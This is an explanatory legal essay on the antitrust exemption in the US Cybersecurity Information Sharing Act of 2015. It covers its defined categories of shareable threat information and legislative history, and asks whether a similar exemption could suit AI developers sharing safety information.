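# The antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and whether its defined categories could work for AI developers

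## Why companies feared sharing threat information with rivals

The US Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) to encourage companies to warn one another, and the government, about attacks on computer systems. Sharing is voluntary, and Congress removed several legal risks for companies that take part. One of those risks came from antitrust law, which stops competitors from acting together at their customers' expense. The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption allows rivals to exchange listed kinds of security information for a security purpose without violating the antitrust laws. It does not protect price-fixing or similar conduct.

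In 2026 the exemption drew interest from outside cybersecurity. The companies that build the most capable AI models are also rivals, and each may learn things that would help the others avoid harm. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggested an exemption for them modeled on the 2015 Act, and members of Congress introduced a similar bill on 23 July 2026. In November, however, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still contained debate over whether existing law is already enough. The fear behind the original exemption goes back to a much older statute.

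### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Read literally, this would prohibit almost any business contract, so the Supreme Court interprets it to forbid only agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. A violation requires an agreement between separate parties, so a bank can raise its fees on its own without breaking section 1, but it can't agree on the increase with another bank.

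Courts judge agreements by one of two tests. Under the first, the per se rule, judges condemn some kinds of agreement without proof of harm in the particular case, because those kinds are so reliably harmful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, lists arrangements to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids as the classic examples. The Justice Department prosecutes such cartels as crimes, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years.

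Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which a court weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. The court compares the actual market with what it would probably have been without the agreement, and asks whether the agreement made it easier or more tempting to raise prices or to cut output, quality or innovation. This takes a lot of evidence about the industry, so even a defendant with a good case may have to pay for a long lawsuit to prove it.

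Exchanges of information can be challenged under either test. Suppose four sellers would all like high prices but have not agreed to set them. Each gains by quietly undercutting the others, which keeps prices down. If the four send each other their current price lists every morning, none of them can undercut quietly, and prices may rise even though the sellers never agreed on a price.

The US government's note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Information Exchanges Between Competitors Under Competition Law* (2010) summarises the case law. Plaintiffs often cite an information exchange as evidence of a price-fixing agreement, but the exchange can also be a violation in itself. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), hardwood makers sent detailed reports on their business to their trade association, prices rose steeply, and the Supreme Court found the reporting scheme unlawful. In *Container Corp.*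 (1969), makers of corrugated boxes told each other, on request, the last price they had charged or quoted. The Court found a violation even though the requests were irregular and the companies had not agreed to stick to any price. The industry had few sellers, and their products were nearly identical.

The Court upheld other exchanges. The one in *Maple Flooring* (1925) covered past sales in aggregate, and nearly all the buyers could read the data too. In *Cement Manufacturers*, the same year, the Court let sellers pool information to stop buyers from manipulating the bidding system. This is probably the old case closest to cybersecurity, since the sellers were sharing information about people who took advantage of them. In *Gypsum* (1978), the Court confirmed that exchanging even price data is not illegal per se, but warned that exchanges of current prices carry the greatest danger.

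Antitrust enforcers still challenge information exchanges on their own, though rarely. The Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) gives notice of a proposed settlement with a company that ran data exchanges among competing chicken, pork and turkey processors. The government alleged that the exchanges themselves restrained trade. The law firm WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) calls this a rare theory for the agencies to pursue.

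### How threat data looks under these tests

In its note for the OECD meeting, the government also listed factors that it and the courts consider when harm has not yet shown up in prices. These include the kind of information, its age, whether the public can see it, how many firms the industry has, how often they talk, whether directly or through an intermediary, and what safeguards they have adopted.

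Sharing a warning about a computer attack raises little concern on what is probably the most important antitrust factor, because the internet address of a malicious server does not reveal a rival's prices. It raises more concern on several other factors. Price surveys become safe when their data is old, aggregated and public, but threat data is useful only when it is fresh and specific, and often only while the attacker does not know that the victims have it. The firms that most need to exchange it may also be few, large and in constant contact.

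The antitrust agencies used to describe a "safety zone" for data exchanges, which FTC staff restated in a 2014 post for a general business audience. A third party had to run the exchange, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five firms had to contribute to each statistic, with none accounting for more than a quarter of its weight. A company could not meet those conditions when warning a competitor about an attack in progress. Exchanges outside the zone were not necessarily unlawful, and the same post named technical cyber threat data as a low-risk case, but a cautious lawyer who started from the general rules would have found no protection in them for such a warning.

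Companies were also cautious because many different parties could bring antitrust cases against them. The Justice Department and the FTC both enforce the federal antitrust laws, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents and can also enforce their own states' antitrust laws. Businesses and individuals can sue too, and they bring most antitrust cases, according to the FTC's guide to the enforcers. The federal provision (govinfo, *Suits by persons injured*) entitles anyone whose business or property is harmed by an antitrust violation to "threefold the damages" plus a reasonable attorney's fee.

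Congress set the damages that high to make private suits worth bringing. In a paper for the OECD's *Relationship Between Public and Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2015), the US government counted 844 private antitrust cases filed in federal district courts in 2014. Plaintiffs' lawyers commonly work for a share of the money recovered, and each member of a cartel is liable for the damage the whole group caused.

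### Two banks and one attacker

Suppose two banks, A and B, compete for the same mortgages in the same city. Bank A discovers that someone has sent its staff a PDF that installs a password-stealing program. Within a day, its engineers know the sender's email address, the file's hash (a short string computed from its contents that identifies it) and the internet address to which the program sends the passwords. Bank B will receive the same PDF next week and could block it with these three details. A's engineers want to share them, and would like B to do the same next time.

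A's lawyer worries that the plan may well count as an agreement between competitors, because each bank expects something back. It also opens a private channel between the banks' employees, and nobody can promise what they will be writing to each other in two years. If both banks raise their fees in the same month, a customer's lawyer will demand to see every message. A smaller bank left out of the channel may call it a boycott. A's lawyer believes that A would win all of these cases but can't cite a court decision on the subject, and a loss would mean paying three times the damages. Meanwhile, most of the benefit of the warning would go to B. The lawyer advises A not to send it, and B's staff open the PDF a week later.

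In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC wrote in their joint *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that some companies hesitated to share cyber threat information because they "have been counseled" that sharing among competitors may raise antitrust concerns. *DOJ and FTC Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, a post on the law blog Inside Privacy, described worries that had spread through the business community.

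In one survey, more than a quarter of IT professionals gave "anti-competitive concerns" as a central reason for staying out of sharing programmes, according to *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, a legal analysis published by the Congressional Research Service in March 2015.

According to the same analysis, courts would probably judge most threat sharing under the rule of reason. It mentions only a few arrangements that might count as per se violations. If two rivals adopted the same new fraud check and also agreed to pass its cost on to customers, they would come close to fixing prices. An agreement to settle for security practices that leave customers with a worse product could also qualify. Neither arrangement has much to do with sharing threat data such as a file hash. But judges make most antitrust law, and no court had decided how it applies to joint defence against cyberattacks,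 so the legal risk remained uncertain.

### The agencies' attempts to reassure

A company unsure about a plan can describe it to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in advance and ask whether the Division would challenge it. The Division answers in a business review letter, which the Department publishes. The FTC has a similar procedure for advisory opinions.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit research body for the energy industry, asked for such a letter in 2000. Three years earlier, a presidential commission had concluded that cooperation and information sharing within industries were the quickest way to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack. EPRI wanted energy companies to exchange "best practices", such as methods for finding weaknesses and plans for recovering after an attack. It also wanted them to share what they knew about security flaws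 in the specific equipment and software they used, and to bring in the manufacturers to fix them. The programme might later add real-time information about attacks.

The Department of Justice (2000) replied on 2 October that it was "not presently inclined" to take action. Its reasoning rested on the limits that EPRI had promised to observe:

- Any firm directly involved in producing or delivering energy could join on equal terms.
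- All information would relate directly to physical security or cybersecurity.
- Participants would not discuss equipment prices, and no company would reveal its own prices, capacity or future plans.
- Nobody would use the programme to negotiate with vendors, and neither EPRI nor any participant would recommend for or against a vendor's products.

The last item deals with a risk peculiar to security data. Competing buyers who tell each other that a product has a security flaw could easily go on to agree not to buy it. EPRI said each company would draw its own conclusions and make its own purchases. With those limits, the Department saw no threat to competition, and it added that the exchange might help competition if it lowered security costs and consumers got the savings.

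The Department had issued similar letters before. In 1998 it cleared exchanges of information about fixing the Year 2000 problem, the feared failure of older software at the turn of the century. In one of those letters, it warned that it would object if companies used the programme as cover for swapping prices.

The April 2014 statement turned the reasoning of the EPRI letter into general guidance. The agencies wrote that they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing. They reasoned that companies that share threat data are almost always trying to protect their networks, which counts in their favour under the rule of reason. The data is also technical, and has little in common with prices, output or business plans. A threat signature, for example, is a string of bits that identifies one piece of malware. Because threat data is such a limited category,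 the agencies thought it unlikely "in the abstract" that sharing it would help anyone raise prices or cut output.

They also called the analysis "intensely fact-driven" and noted that an exchange used as a cover for price fixing would still raise antitrust issues. In *FTC and DOJ*, the law firm Cooley pointed out to its clients that the statement changed no policy and reaffirmed what the Justice Department had written fourteen years before.

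In October 2014 the Department of Justice cleared a second scheme, TruSTAR, a commercial platform where companies could post anonymous reports of attacks and work out responses together. Members had to agree beforehand not to share competitively sensitive information.

### What guidance could not do

A business review letter states how one agency intends to treat one proposal at the time of writing. In the EPRI letter, the Department of Justice reserved the right to sue later if the programme harmed competition in practice. That wording is standard, and the letter may be enough to reassure a company that mainly fears the Department.

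However, most antitrust suits come from plaintiffs other than the Department. The Congressional Research Service's main criticism was that even if both federal agencies promised never to sue over cybersecurity cooperation, an aggrieved private party still could. A private plaintiff would have to show an injury of its own, which limits who could sue, but plausible plaintiffs include the small bank outside the channel and a software vendor that loses several customers in the month after they shared information about its product. A judge might find the 2014 statement persuasive but would be free to disregard it.

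States can also disagree with the Justice Department. The US government gave an example from merger law in a footnote to its 2015 paper for the OECD. In 2007 the department closed its investigation of a merger between school bus companies after they sold off one operation, but eleven states then sued under federal antitrust law.

According to the law firm Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014), written that same month, the agencies' policy statement offered no liability protection and no "safe harbor", and wanting one had been a main reason companies supported legislation.

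Agencies can also withdraw guidance. The 2014 statement took its test from the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which the two agencies issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. They also withdrew the health care policy statements, the source of the old safety zone, as the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* recounts. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026, and according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) they were still working on it in July. A company that built a sharing programme on the 2014 reasoning would have lost part of the guidance supporting it ten years later, even though the Sherman Act had not changed.

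### The case that antitrust was never the obstacle

Bill Baer, who headed the Antitrust Division in 2014, dismissed the antitrust worry. In *Assistant Attorney General Bill Baer Speaks at the Pen and Pad Briefing*, he called the matter "an antitrust no-brainer" and said companies would have no antitrust problem if they didn't discuss prices or output.

Much of the record supports Baer. For years before Congress acted, companies had shared warnings within their sectors through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision on the subject. When the agencies wrote their 2014 statement, the EPRI proposal was still the only cybersecurity exchange the Antitrust Division had reviewed. If fear of antitrust law had been holding back companies across the economy, more of them would probably have requested a review, since the procedure was free and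 open to all.

Companies also had reasons not to share that no exemption could remove. *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, another Congressional Research Service report, lists economic incentives alongside perceived legal risk, since what a firm shares may benefit its competitors. A separate report from the service, on the bills before Congress in 2015, cautions that they might do little to reduce companies' resistance to sharing. Antitrust was also only one of the lawyers' concerns, along with privacy and wiretapping law, negligence suits and the chance that data given to the government would end up in public records.

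Still, the absence of lawsuits is limited evidence, because companies that do not share information cannot be sued for sharing it. The survey figure is also weak evidence that antitrust deterred sharing, since people may cite legal risk because it is a respectable reason. The sceptics seem right about the law, but only partly right about how companies behaved. Bank A gains so little from warning B that even a small legal risk can be enough to stop it. Antitrust would then be a real but minor obstacle, and removing it should not be expected to increase sharing greatly.

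### From the failed bills to the 2015 Act

Congress began working on the problem well before the agencies issued their statement. In 2011 the Obama administration sent it a broad cybersecurity proposal, which the law firm Hunton said included provisions to encourage companies to share information with each other and with the government. By July 2012 the Congressional Research Service was listing antitrust law among the possible obstacles to sharing that the pending bills might address. The House of Representatives passed one of those bills, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, in 2012 and again in 2013, but the Senate passed neither version. A 2014 Senate bill never reached a floor vote.

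The version that succeeded was S. 754, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence took up on 12 March 2015. In its report on the bill, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), the committee blamed "the specter of litigation" for discouraging companies from monitoring their networks and sharing what they found. The committee wrote that the bill allowed rivals to share security information, and acknowledged that such sharing might otherwise violate antitrust law.

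Most of the debate in 2015 was about what would happen to customers' personal information caught up in the shared data, rather than about antitrust, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The Senate passed the bill in October. Congress then put a revised text in the year-end spending law, as Title I of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015. President Obama signed it on 18 December 2015, about 20 months after the agencies had declared that antitrust was no roadblock.

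The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had also written that it did not mean to shield anti-competitive behaviour "under the guise of cybersecurity". To avoid doing so, it relied heavily on a definition that it described as an "exhaustive list" of the types of threat information companies could share.

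## What counts as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure

That list is in section 102 of the 2015 Act, which defines eighteen terms. Two of them, "cyber threat indicator" and "defensive measure", name the information that companies may share. Several of the others matter mainly because these two depend on them. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) contains all eighteen as Congress passed them. In December 2022 Congress moved the main ones, almost word for word, to a common list for federal cybersecurity law in section 650 of title 6, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024).

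Congress also told the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security to publish guidance on what qualifies. The current edition, *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice, 2024), contains dozens of examples. It lacks the force of law, so a court could read the definitions differently, but it shows how the government understands them.

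### "Necessary to describe or identify"

A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" at least one item on the Act's list. A company under attack usually holds far more information than that. Suppose Bank A copies the whole hard drive of an employee who opened the malicious PDF. Besides the PDF, the drive contains mortgage applications, staff emails and perhaps a draft of next month's rates. According to the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, sharing the entire drive may fall outside the Act, while indicators extracted from it would be eligible for protection. The same applies to network logs shared in bulk.

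But the two departments read "necessary" to cover more than the bare minimum. A company that reports strange logins can include examples of the same user's normal behaviour, because the strange logins mean little without that comparison. A description of how a system ran before a break-in can also qualify if it is needed to explain the attacker's method.

Because the definition says "describe or identify", information only has to do one of the two. A file's hash identifies a piece of malware without showing how it works. An account of how an intruder moved through a network describes an attack, even if it wouldn't help anyone recognise the next one.

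### The seven attributes

Most of the examples in this list come from the two departments. The others use Bank A or, under (G), involve some guesswork.

- (A) Malicious reconnaissance. This is a method of probing or watching a system to find its weaknesses, if the method is associated with a known or suspected threat. A company's web server logs might show that one internet address keeps testing whether the company has installed a recent security patch.
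- (B) A method of defeating a security control or exploiting a security vulnerability. A researcher might discover a technique that lets outsiders into an industrial control system.
- (C) A security vulnerability, including odd activity that suggests one exists. A software publisher might find a flaw in its own product. Nobody needs to have attacked it yet.
- (D) A method of getting a legitimate user to help an attacker unwittingly. Bank A's PDF belongs here, because it relies on an employee to open it.
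- (E) Malicious cyber command and control, which means a method for identifying, reaching or using a system remotely without authorization. A researcher could share the addresses of the servers that direct a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.
- (F) The actual or potential harm caused by an incident, including a description of any stolen information. After a break-in, an engineering company could name the types of engineering files that the intruders took, to warn companies that hold similar ones.
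- (G) Any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law prohibits disclosing it. The departments treat the time of an unauthorized access as shareable. It fits none of the earlier items neatly, so it probably qualifies here.

The final item, (H), covers any combination of these. Describing an attack often requires more than one item. Bank A's warning would combine the method of deception under (D) with the address that receives the stolen passwords, which probably falls under (E).

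In a February 2015 discussion draft from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, (F) covered "information exfiltrated when it is necessary in order to describe a cybersecurity threat". That could arguably have included the files themselves that an attacker copied out. The bill the committee reported the next month covered only "a description of" the exfiltrated information. The change matters for competitors because a company whose price lists are stolen can warn its rivals that hackers are after price lists, but (F) does not cover the lists themselves.

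Section 102 left "incident" undefined, so (F) could have been read to include accidental failures. The definition in the 2022 list requires an incident to jeopardise a system or its information "without lawful authority", which ties (F) more closely to intrusions.

### From the list back to a computer system

Several items on the list contain defined terms whose definitions contain further defined terms. Suppose Bank A's help desk resets an employee's password for any caller who knows that employee's birthday. Whether that weakness qualifies under (C) depends on a chain of these definitions.

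1. A security vulnerability is any attribute of "hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control. The help desk's reset rule is a procedure, so it could qualify even though no software is at fault.
2. Security controls are the management, operational and technical controls that protect against "an unauthorized effort to adversely affect" a system or its information. The effort may be aimed at confidentiality (who can see the data), integrity (whether it stays accurate) or availability (whether it is there when people need it). The bank's passwords are such a control.
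3. An information system is, roughly, any organised set of resources for handling information. Congress took the core meaning from another statute and added industrial control systems, such as the programmable controllers that run machinery. The bank's network is an information system.

So the reset rule qualifies. A procedure that led the same help desk to keep quoting customers the wrong mortgage rate would also be flawed, but it would not qualify, because it would not help anyone get past a security control.

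The definitions also depend on the term "cybersecurity threat", which means an action "on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. An action that may lead to an attempt to cause harm is enough, even if no attempt or harm follows. A stranger's scan of Bank A's network could therefore count before anyone tries to get in.

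Both definitions ultimately depend on an unauthorized effort against a computer system or the data in it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said it meant to exclude authorized activity that accidentally causes harm, such as a user taking up a great deal of bandwidth. An armed robbery at a bank branch also falls outside the definitions, even if other banks would want a warning. This limit matters for AI because some of its dangers don't involve a break-in.

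### Speech and broken terms of service

Congress limited the definition of "cybersecurity threat" in two ways. The first limit excludes actions that the First Amendment protects. Suppose a newspaper reports on its website that a bank's customer portal is poorly secured. Publishing the article is an action through an information system, and it may well lead someone to attempt a break-in, so without the limit the article could count as a cybersecurity threat. The committee added that hackers could not use the limit to pass off theft or destruction of property as protected speech.

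The other limit leaves out any action that "solely" violates a consumer term of service or licensing agreement. For example, giving a false birthday when joining a social network may break the site's terms, but it isn't a cybersecurity threat for that reason alone. Many sites' terms also forbid attacks such as spreading malware, which still count as threats because they do more than break the terms.

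The February draft had a narrower version of this exclusion, which applied only if the action did not "otherwise constitute unauthorized access". Under that condition, a company could have argued that breaking its consumer terms ended a person's permission to use the service and so made their access unauthorized. The committee removed the condition in March.

The exclusion covers only consumer agreements, so a customer's breach of a contract between two businesses is not automatically excluded. The breach would still count as a threat only if it involved a possible unauthorized effort against a system.

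Neither limit applies directly to (B), (C) or (D), which depend on security controls and vulnerabilities instead of "cybersecurity threat". The bank can tell others about the hole in its portal because it is still a vulnerability, even though the newspaper's article is not a threat.

### Defensive measures

An indicator describes a danger, and a defensive measure is used against it. The Act's definition of a defensive measure covers any step or tool, such as a device, procedure or signature, that people use on an information system or its data to detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. If Bank A shares the address of the server that collects the stolen passwords, it is sharing an indicator, but a firewall rule that blocks traffic to that address is a defensive measure. The departments' other examples include a signature that lets intrusion detection software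 recognise a phishing campaign.

The definition of a defensive measure has no equivalent of "necessary to describe or identify", so in that respect it is looser than the definition of an indicator. The measure must still work against a threat or vulnerability.

The main restriction on defensive measures protects other people's systems. A measure does not qualify if it destroys, makes unusable, substantially harms or provides unauthorized access to a system or the information on it, unless the company using the measure owns that system or information or has consent from someone entitled to give it. Bank A can block the attacker's server but can't "hack back" by breaking into it to delete the stolen passwords. One reason for caution is that the attacker may have hijacked the server from an innocent business.

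A measure that involves unauthorized access does not count as a defensive measure, even if it does no damage, according to the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice. A measure with minor side effects can still count, for example if Bank A's filter slightly disrupts a neighbouring network. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that this would be true whether or not the bank had intended or foreseen the disruption.

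The February discussion draft called these measures "countermeasures" and treated harm to outsiders quite differently.

| | February 2015 draft | March 2015 bill | 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Countermeasure | Defensive measure | Defensive measure |
| What it must do | Prevent or mitigate | Detect, prevent or mitigate | Detect, prevent or mitigate |
| Where the limit on harm appears | In a separate rule about operating countermeasures | In the definition | In the definition |
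| Does the limit cover only intentional harm? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it mention unauthorized access? | No | No | Yes |

Where the limit appears matters most for sharing. Under the February draft, a program designed to wreck an attacker's computer was still a countermeasure, so the draft would have authorized companies to share it even though it gave them no authority to operate it. The committee moved the limit into the definition, which took such programs out of the sharing provisions as well.

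The words about unauthorized access came later. During the Senate debate on 27 October 2015, Senator Dick Durbin credited the bill's managers, Senate Select Committee on Intelligence chairman Richard Burr and vice chairman Dianne Feinstein, with making clear that companies could not use defensive measures to get into each other's networks.

### A phishing email, part by part

The two departments work through the example of a phishing email. Each part of it would apply to the message that Bank A received as follows.

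| Part of the email | Usually shareable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, subject line, message ID, name of the mailing software | Yes | Other companies can search for them |
| Malicious link or attachment | Yes | It is the means of attack |
| Text of the message | Yes | It shows how the attacker fools people |
| Names and addresses of the recipients | No | Others can usually spot the email without them |
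| General type of recipient, such as "senior management" | Yes | It warns likely targets without naming anyone |
| A recipient's medical condition, used to make the email convincing | No | It is enough to report that the emails mention medical details |

These answers combine the definition with a separate duty to remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Some depend on the facts. If an attacker takes over one person's account at a large corporation and sends phishing emails from it, other companies need that person's full email address, because blocking all mail from the corporation would stop far too many genuine messages. Sometimes the names of the people targeted also help predict who will be targeted next.

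If Bank A wrote a rule to block messages from the sender's address, the rule would be a defensive measure.

The departments deal mainly with privacy, but the method also works for commercial secrets. Suppose the attacker had obtained Bank A's unannounced mortgage rate and quoted it in the email to make the message look as if it came from head office. The text of a phishing email generally qualifies as an indicator, but Bank B doesn't need the rate to recognise the email. The rate is therefore probably not "necessary", and Bank A should black it out before sending the rest.

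Software can do some of this sorting. The departments recommend standard forms with fixed fields for things like internet addresses, file hashes and domain names. If a form has no field for mortgage rates, it is harder to send them by mistake.

### Are the terms narrow?

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called its definition of a cyber threat indicator "narrow". It wrote that the definition limited sharing to attackers' techniques and malware, and excluded sensitive personal and business information on victims' networks.

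That is a fair description of (A) to (E), but (F) covers more than techniques and malware, and (G) is hard to reconcile with the phrase "exhaustive list". A list that ends with "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat" is exhaustive only in the sense that everything on it must relate to a threat or a vulnerability. The departments have read the list broadly. Their examples include the cost of repairing the damage, the names of breached companies, and operating data from industrial equipment. They added examples in 2020 and clarifications in 2024.

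Unlike the other items, item (G) covers an attribute only if its disclosure is "not otherwise prohibited by law". The Act authorizes sharing under (A) to (F) despite other laws, but it seems to leave those laws in place for (G). A plaintiff might argue that antitrust law is one of them, so an exchange that would violate antitrust law cannot qualify under (G). A court would probably reject this argument, because it would leave the antitrust exemption with no effect for that item. Still, a careful lawyer would try to fit the information under (A) to (F) first.

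In 2015 the strongest criticism of the definitions came from people worried about privacy. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2015), a digital rights group, argued in July that the Senate bill could turn a cybersecurity programme into "a back door wiretap". It said agencies could use indicators for law enforcement unrelated to cybersecurity, and that the information would go immediately to several agencies, including the National Security Agency. The group also thought the bill did not effectively require companies to remove irrelevant personal details before sharing indicators. A wider definition of an indicator could let more of those details reach the government.

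During the October debate, Senator Al Franken called the definitions of "cybersecurity threat" and "cyber threat indicator" "too broad and too vague" and proposed tighter wording. Under his amendment, an action would have been a threat only if it was at least "reasonably likely" to lead to an attempt to harm a system, whereas the bill required only that it "may" do so. Franken argued that the change would help security as well as privacy, and cited a Department of Homeland Security warning about agencies receiving too much of the wrong kind of information.

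Burr replied that companies needed certainty before they would share anything: "if you don't want them to share, then provide uncertainty." For example, when Bank A notices a stranger scanning its network, it can say immediately that the scan may lead to an attack. But to say that an attack is reasonably likely, it has to estimate a probability, and someone who later sues the bank can dispute the estimate. Feinstein made a similar point about Franken's amendment and two others. She argued that they would replace clear requirements with a subjective standard and make companies worry about being sued.

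Their argument was plausible, but it overstated how much "reasonable" standards worried businesses. Senator Dean Heller, who wanted to use "reasonably believes" in the rules on removing personal information, pointed out that the House had already passed a bill holding companies to that standard, and that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had praised it. Burr responded by reading out the Chamber's objection to Heller's amendment, which was that such words are hard to interpret. The Senate rejected Franken's amendment by 60 votes to 35.

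The managers' amendment also limited sharing to "cybersecurity purposes", whereas the March version had let companies share information for any purpose the bill permitted. A business coalition welcomed the change in a paper from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2015). A cybersecurity purpose is the purpose of protecting a system, or the information in it, from a cybersecurity threat or security vulnerability. The Center for Democracy and Technology later called this definition "quite broad" because it includes physical threats to a system, but thought it might still make companies more careful.

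The purpose test can matter a great deal between competitors. If hackers have hidden malicious code in a software company's product, the departments say a security researcher could name the company to the product's users so they can check their systems. A competitor that shared the same information to sell its own product would not have a cybersecurity purpose.

Franken was right that the definitions are loose, since they set a low bar for what counts as a threat and allow many kinds of detail about it. But the committee was also right that they cover a narrow subject, which probably matters more for antitrust. Information shared under loose definitions can expose a lot about people, but technical threat data usually reveals little about a rival's business, as the antitrust agencies had noted in 2014.

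A few of the departments' examples could reveal commercially sensitive information. The departments would let a company share data on the operating conditions of an industrial control system that failed earlier than expected, if the company suspected that someone had exploited a vulnerability. If two oil refineries exchanged this data, each could learn how much the other was producing. A software vendor that lists the victims of an attack on its product is also naming some of its customers. The words "necessary" and "cybersecurity purpose" limit such sharing. A refinery might have to send a rival one day's readings to explain a suspicious failure, but it would struggle to justify sending them every week.

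## How the antitrust exemption works

The antitrust exemption is section 104(e) of the 2015 Act. Under its main sentence, in the *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code, two or more private entities do not violate "any provision of antitrust laws" by exchanging certain things for cybersecurity purposes. Whether the exemption protects a company depends on who took part, what they exchanged and why.

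Suppose C and D are rival cloud companies that rent computing power and storage to other businesses. C discovers that an intruder has rented some of its servers and is using them to break into businesses' storage accounts with stolen passwords. The intruder rents servers from D too. C's security team wants to send D:

- the intruder's internet addresses and an account of how the break-ins work
- a rule that detects the break-ins in a storage system's logs
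- the names of the businesses that the intruder has attacked
- two engineers, for a week, to help D search its own systems

### Private entities

C and D are private entities, a term that covers almost any person, company or nonprofit organization. The U.S. Code definition includes a company's officers, employees and agents, so the exemption protects the engineer who sends the message as well as C itself. This matters because prosecutors can bring criminal antitrust charges against individuals.

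Most government bodies do not qualify, but a city that runs an electric utility does. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice say that a foreign company can also qualify, unless it meets the legal definition of a "foreign power".

Congress set no limit on the participants' size or market share. C and D could be the two largest companies in the market and could leave out everyone else. By contrast, the antitrust agencies' old safety zone for data exchanges required at least five contributors. Under section 104(f), sharing information with one company gives no other company a right to it, so a smaller cloud company can't use the Act to demand a copy of C's warning. However, section 108(e) leaves boycotts unprotected.

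### Indicators, defensive measures and "assistance"

The intruder's addresses and methods are cyber threat indicators, and the detection rule is a defensive measure. The exemption applies to companies that "exchange or provide" these things, so C doesn't have to get anything back from D.

It is less clear whether C could share the names of the attacked businesses. In a similar example from the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice, a cloud provider finds an attacker using its rented servers, and may give the government the names of the affected organizations if this helps to warn them. By the same reasoning, C could probably give D the names of D's own customers, since D can warn them. But the names of businesses that have accounts only with C would do little for D's security, and D's sales staff could use them to find new customers. C would struggle to show that those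 names were "necessary", and the carve-out separately excludes exchanges of customer lists.

The two engineers come under another category in section 104(e), "assistance relating to the prevention, investigation, or mitigation of a cybersecurity threat", because they are neither an indicator nor a defensive measure. Congress did not define "assistance", but in ordinary English it would cover lending staff or spare servers, giving advice, and analyzing malware together. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Cybersecurity Act of 2015*, which reflects negotiations among four congressional committees, also lists "assisting" separately from exchanging threat information.

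This makes the exemption broader than its two defined categories suggest, and it may even cover information that fits neither. Suppose C's engineers explain how C lays out its storage network, so that D can copy a safer design. The layout isn't needed to describe the intruder, but explaining it helps D keep the intruder out.

A company could argue that advice consists of information, and that engineers can't help anyone without communicating. A plaintiff would point out that section 104(e)(2) distinguishes "information that is exchanged" from "assistance provided". Congress would have gained little by defining indicators so carefully if all helpful information counted as assistance. A court would probably protect what the engineers need to tell D in the course of the work, but not a file of C's network plans that someone had labelled "assistance". Anyone who adapts the Act's list for another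 field will have to decide whether to copy the open-ended word "assistance".

### The purpose of the exchange

C must act for a cybersecurity purpose. Section 104(e)(2) adds that the companies must exchange information or provide assistance "in order to assist with" at least one of two things:

- (A) efforts to prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat to a system or its information
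- (B) communicating an indicator to help prevent, investigate or mitigate the effect of such a threat

Both requirements concern what C is trying to do. If D searches its systems and finds no intruder, C's warning is still protected.

The two requirements overlap almost completely, except that a cybersecurity purpose includes protecting a system from a security vulnerability, while section 104(e)(2) mentions only threats. If C told D about a flaw in storage software that both companies use, and no attacker had found it yet, a plaintiff could argue that there was no threat. The argument is weak, because fixing the flaw would help prevent a threat.

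The overlap may have come from an older statute. The U.S. Congress' *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) created a temporary antitrust exemption for companies working together on the Year 2000 problem. Two permitted purposes, worded much like (A) and (B), defined the whole exemption. Congress seems to have kept both purposes in the 2015 Act and added a list of what companies may exchange.

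The 2015 exemption also omits some of the older statute's restrictions. The 1998 exemption covered conduct "solely for the purpose of and limited to" the two purposes, and Congress instructed courts to construe it "narrowly". The 2015 exemption contains neither phrase. This could matter if C wants to stop the intruder but also hopes that D will help it in return one day. Under the 1998 wording, a plaintiff could have argued that C's second motive disqualified it from the exemption. Under the 2015 wording, a genuine cybersecurity purpose is probably enough. The difference may be smaller than it looks, though, since courts tend to read antitrust exemptions narrowly without being told to.

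Who receives the information can be evidence of why it was shared. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice consider it appropriate to share more detail with people who can use it to protect systems, but are more doubtful about publishing victims' names widely. C would be safer sending its warning to D's security team than to an industry mailing list.

### Which laws stop applying

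An exchange that meets these tests does not violate the antitrust laws. The exemption therefore gives C much more protection than the agencies' 2014 policy statement did. It binds the Justice Department, the FTC, the states and private plaintiffs, and it rules out criminal charges and triple damages under those laws, since both require a violation.

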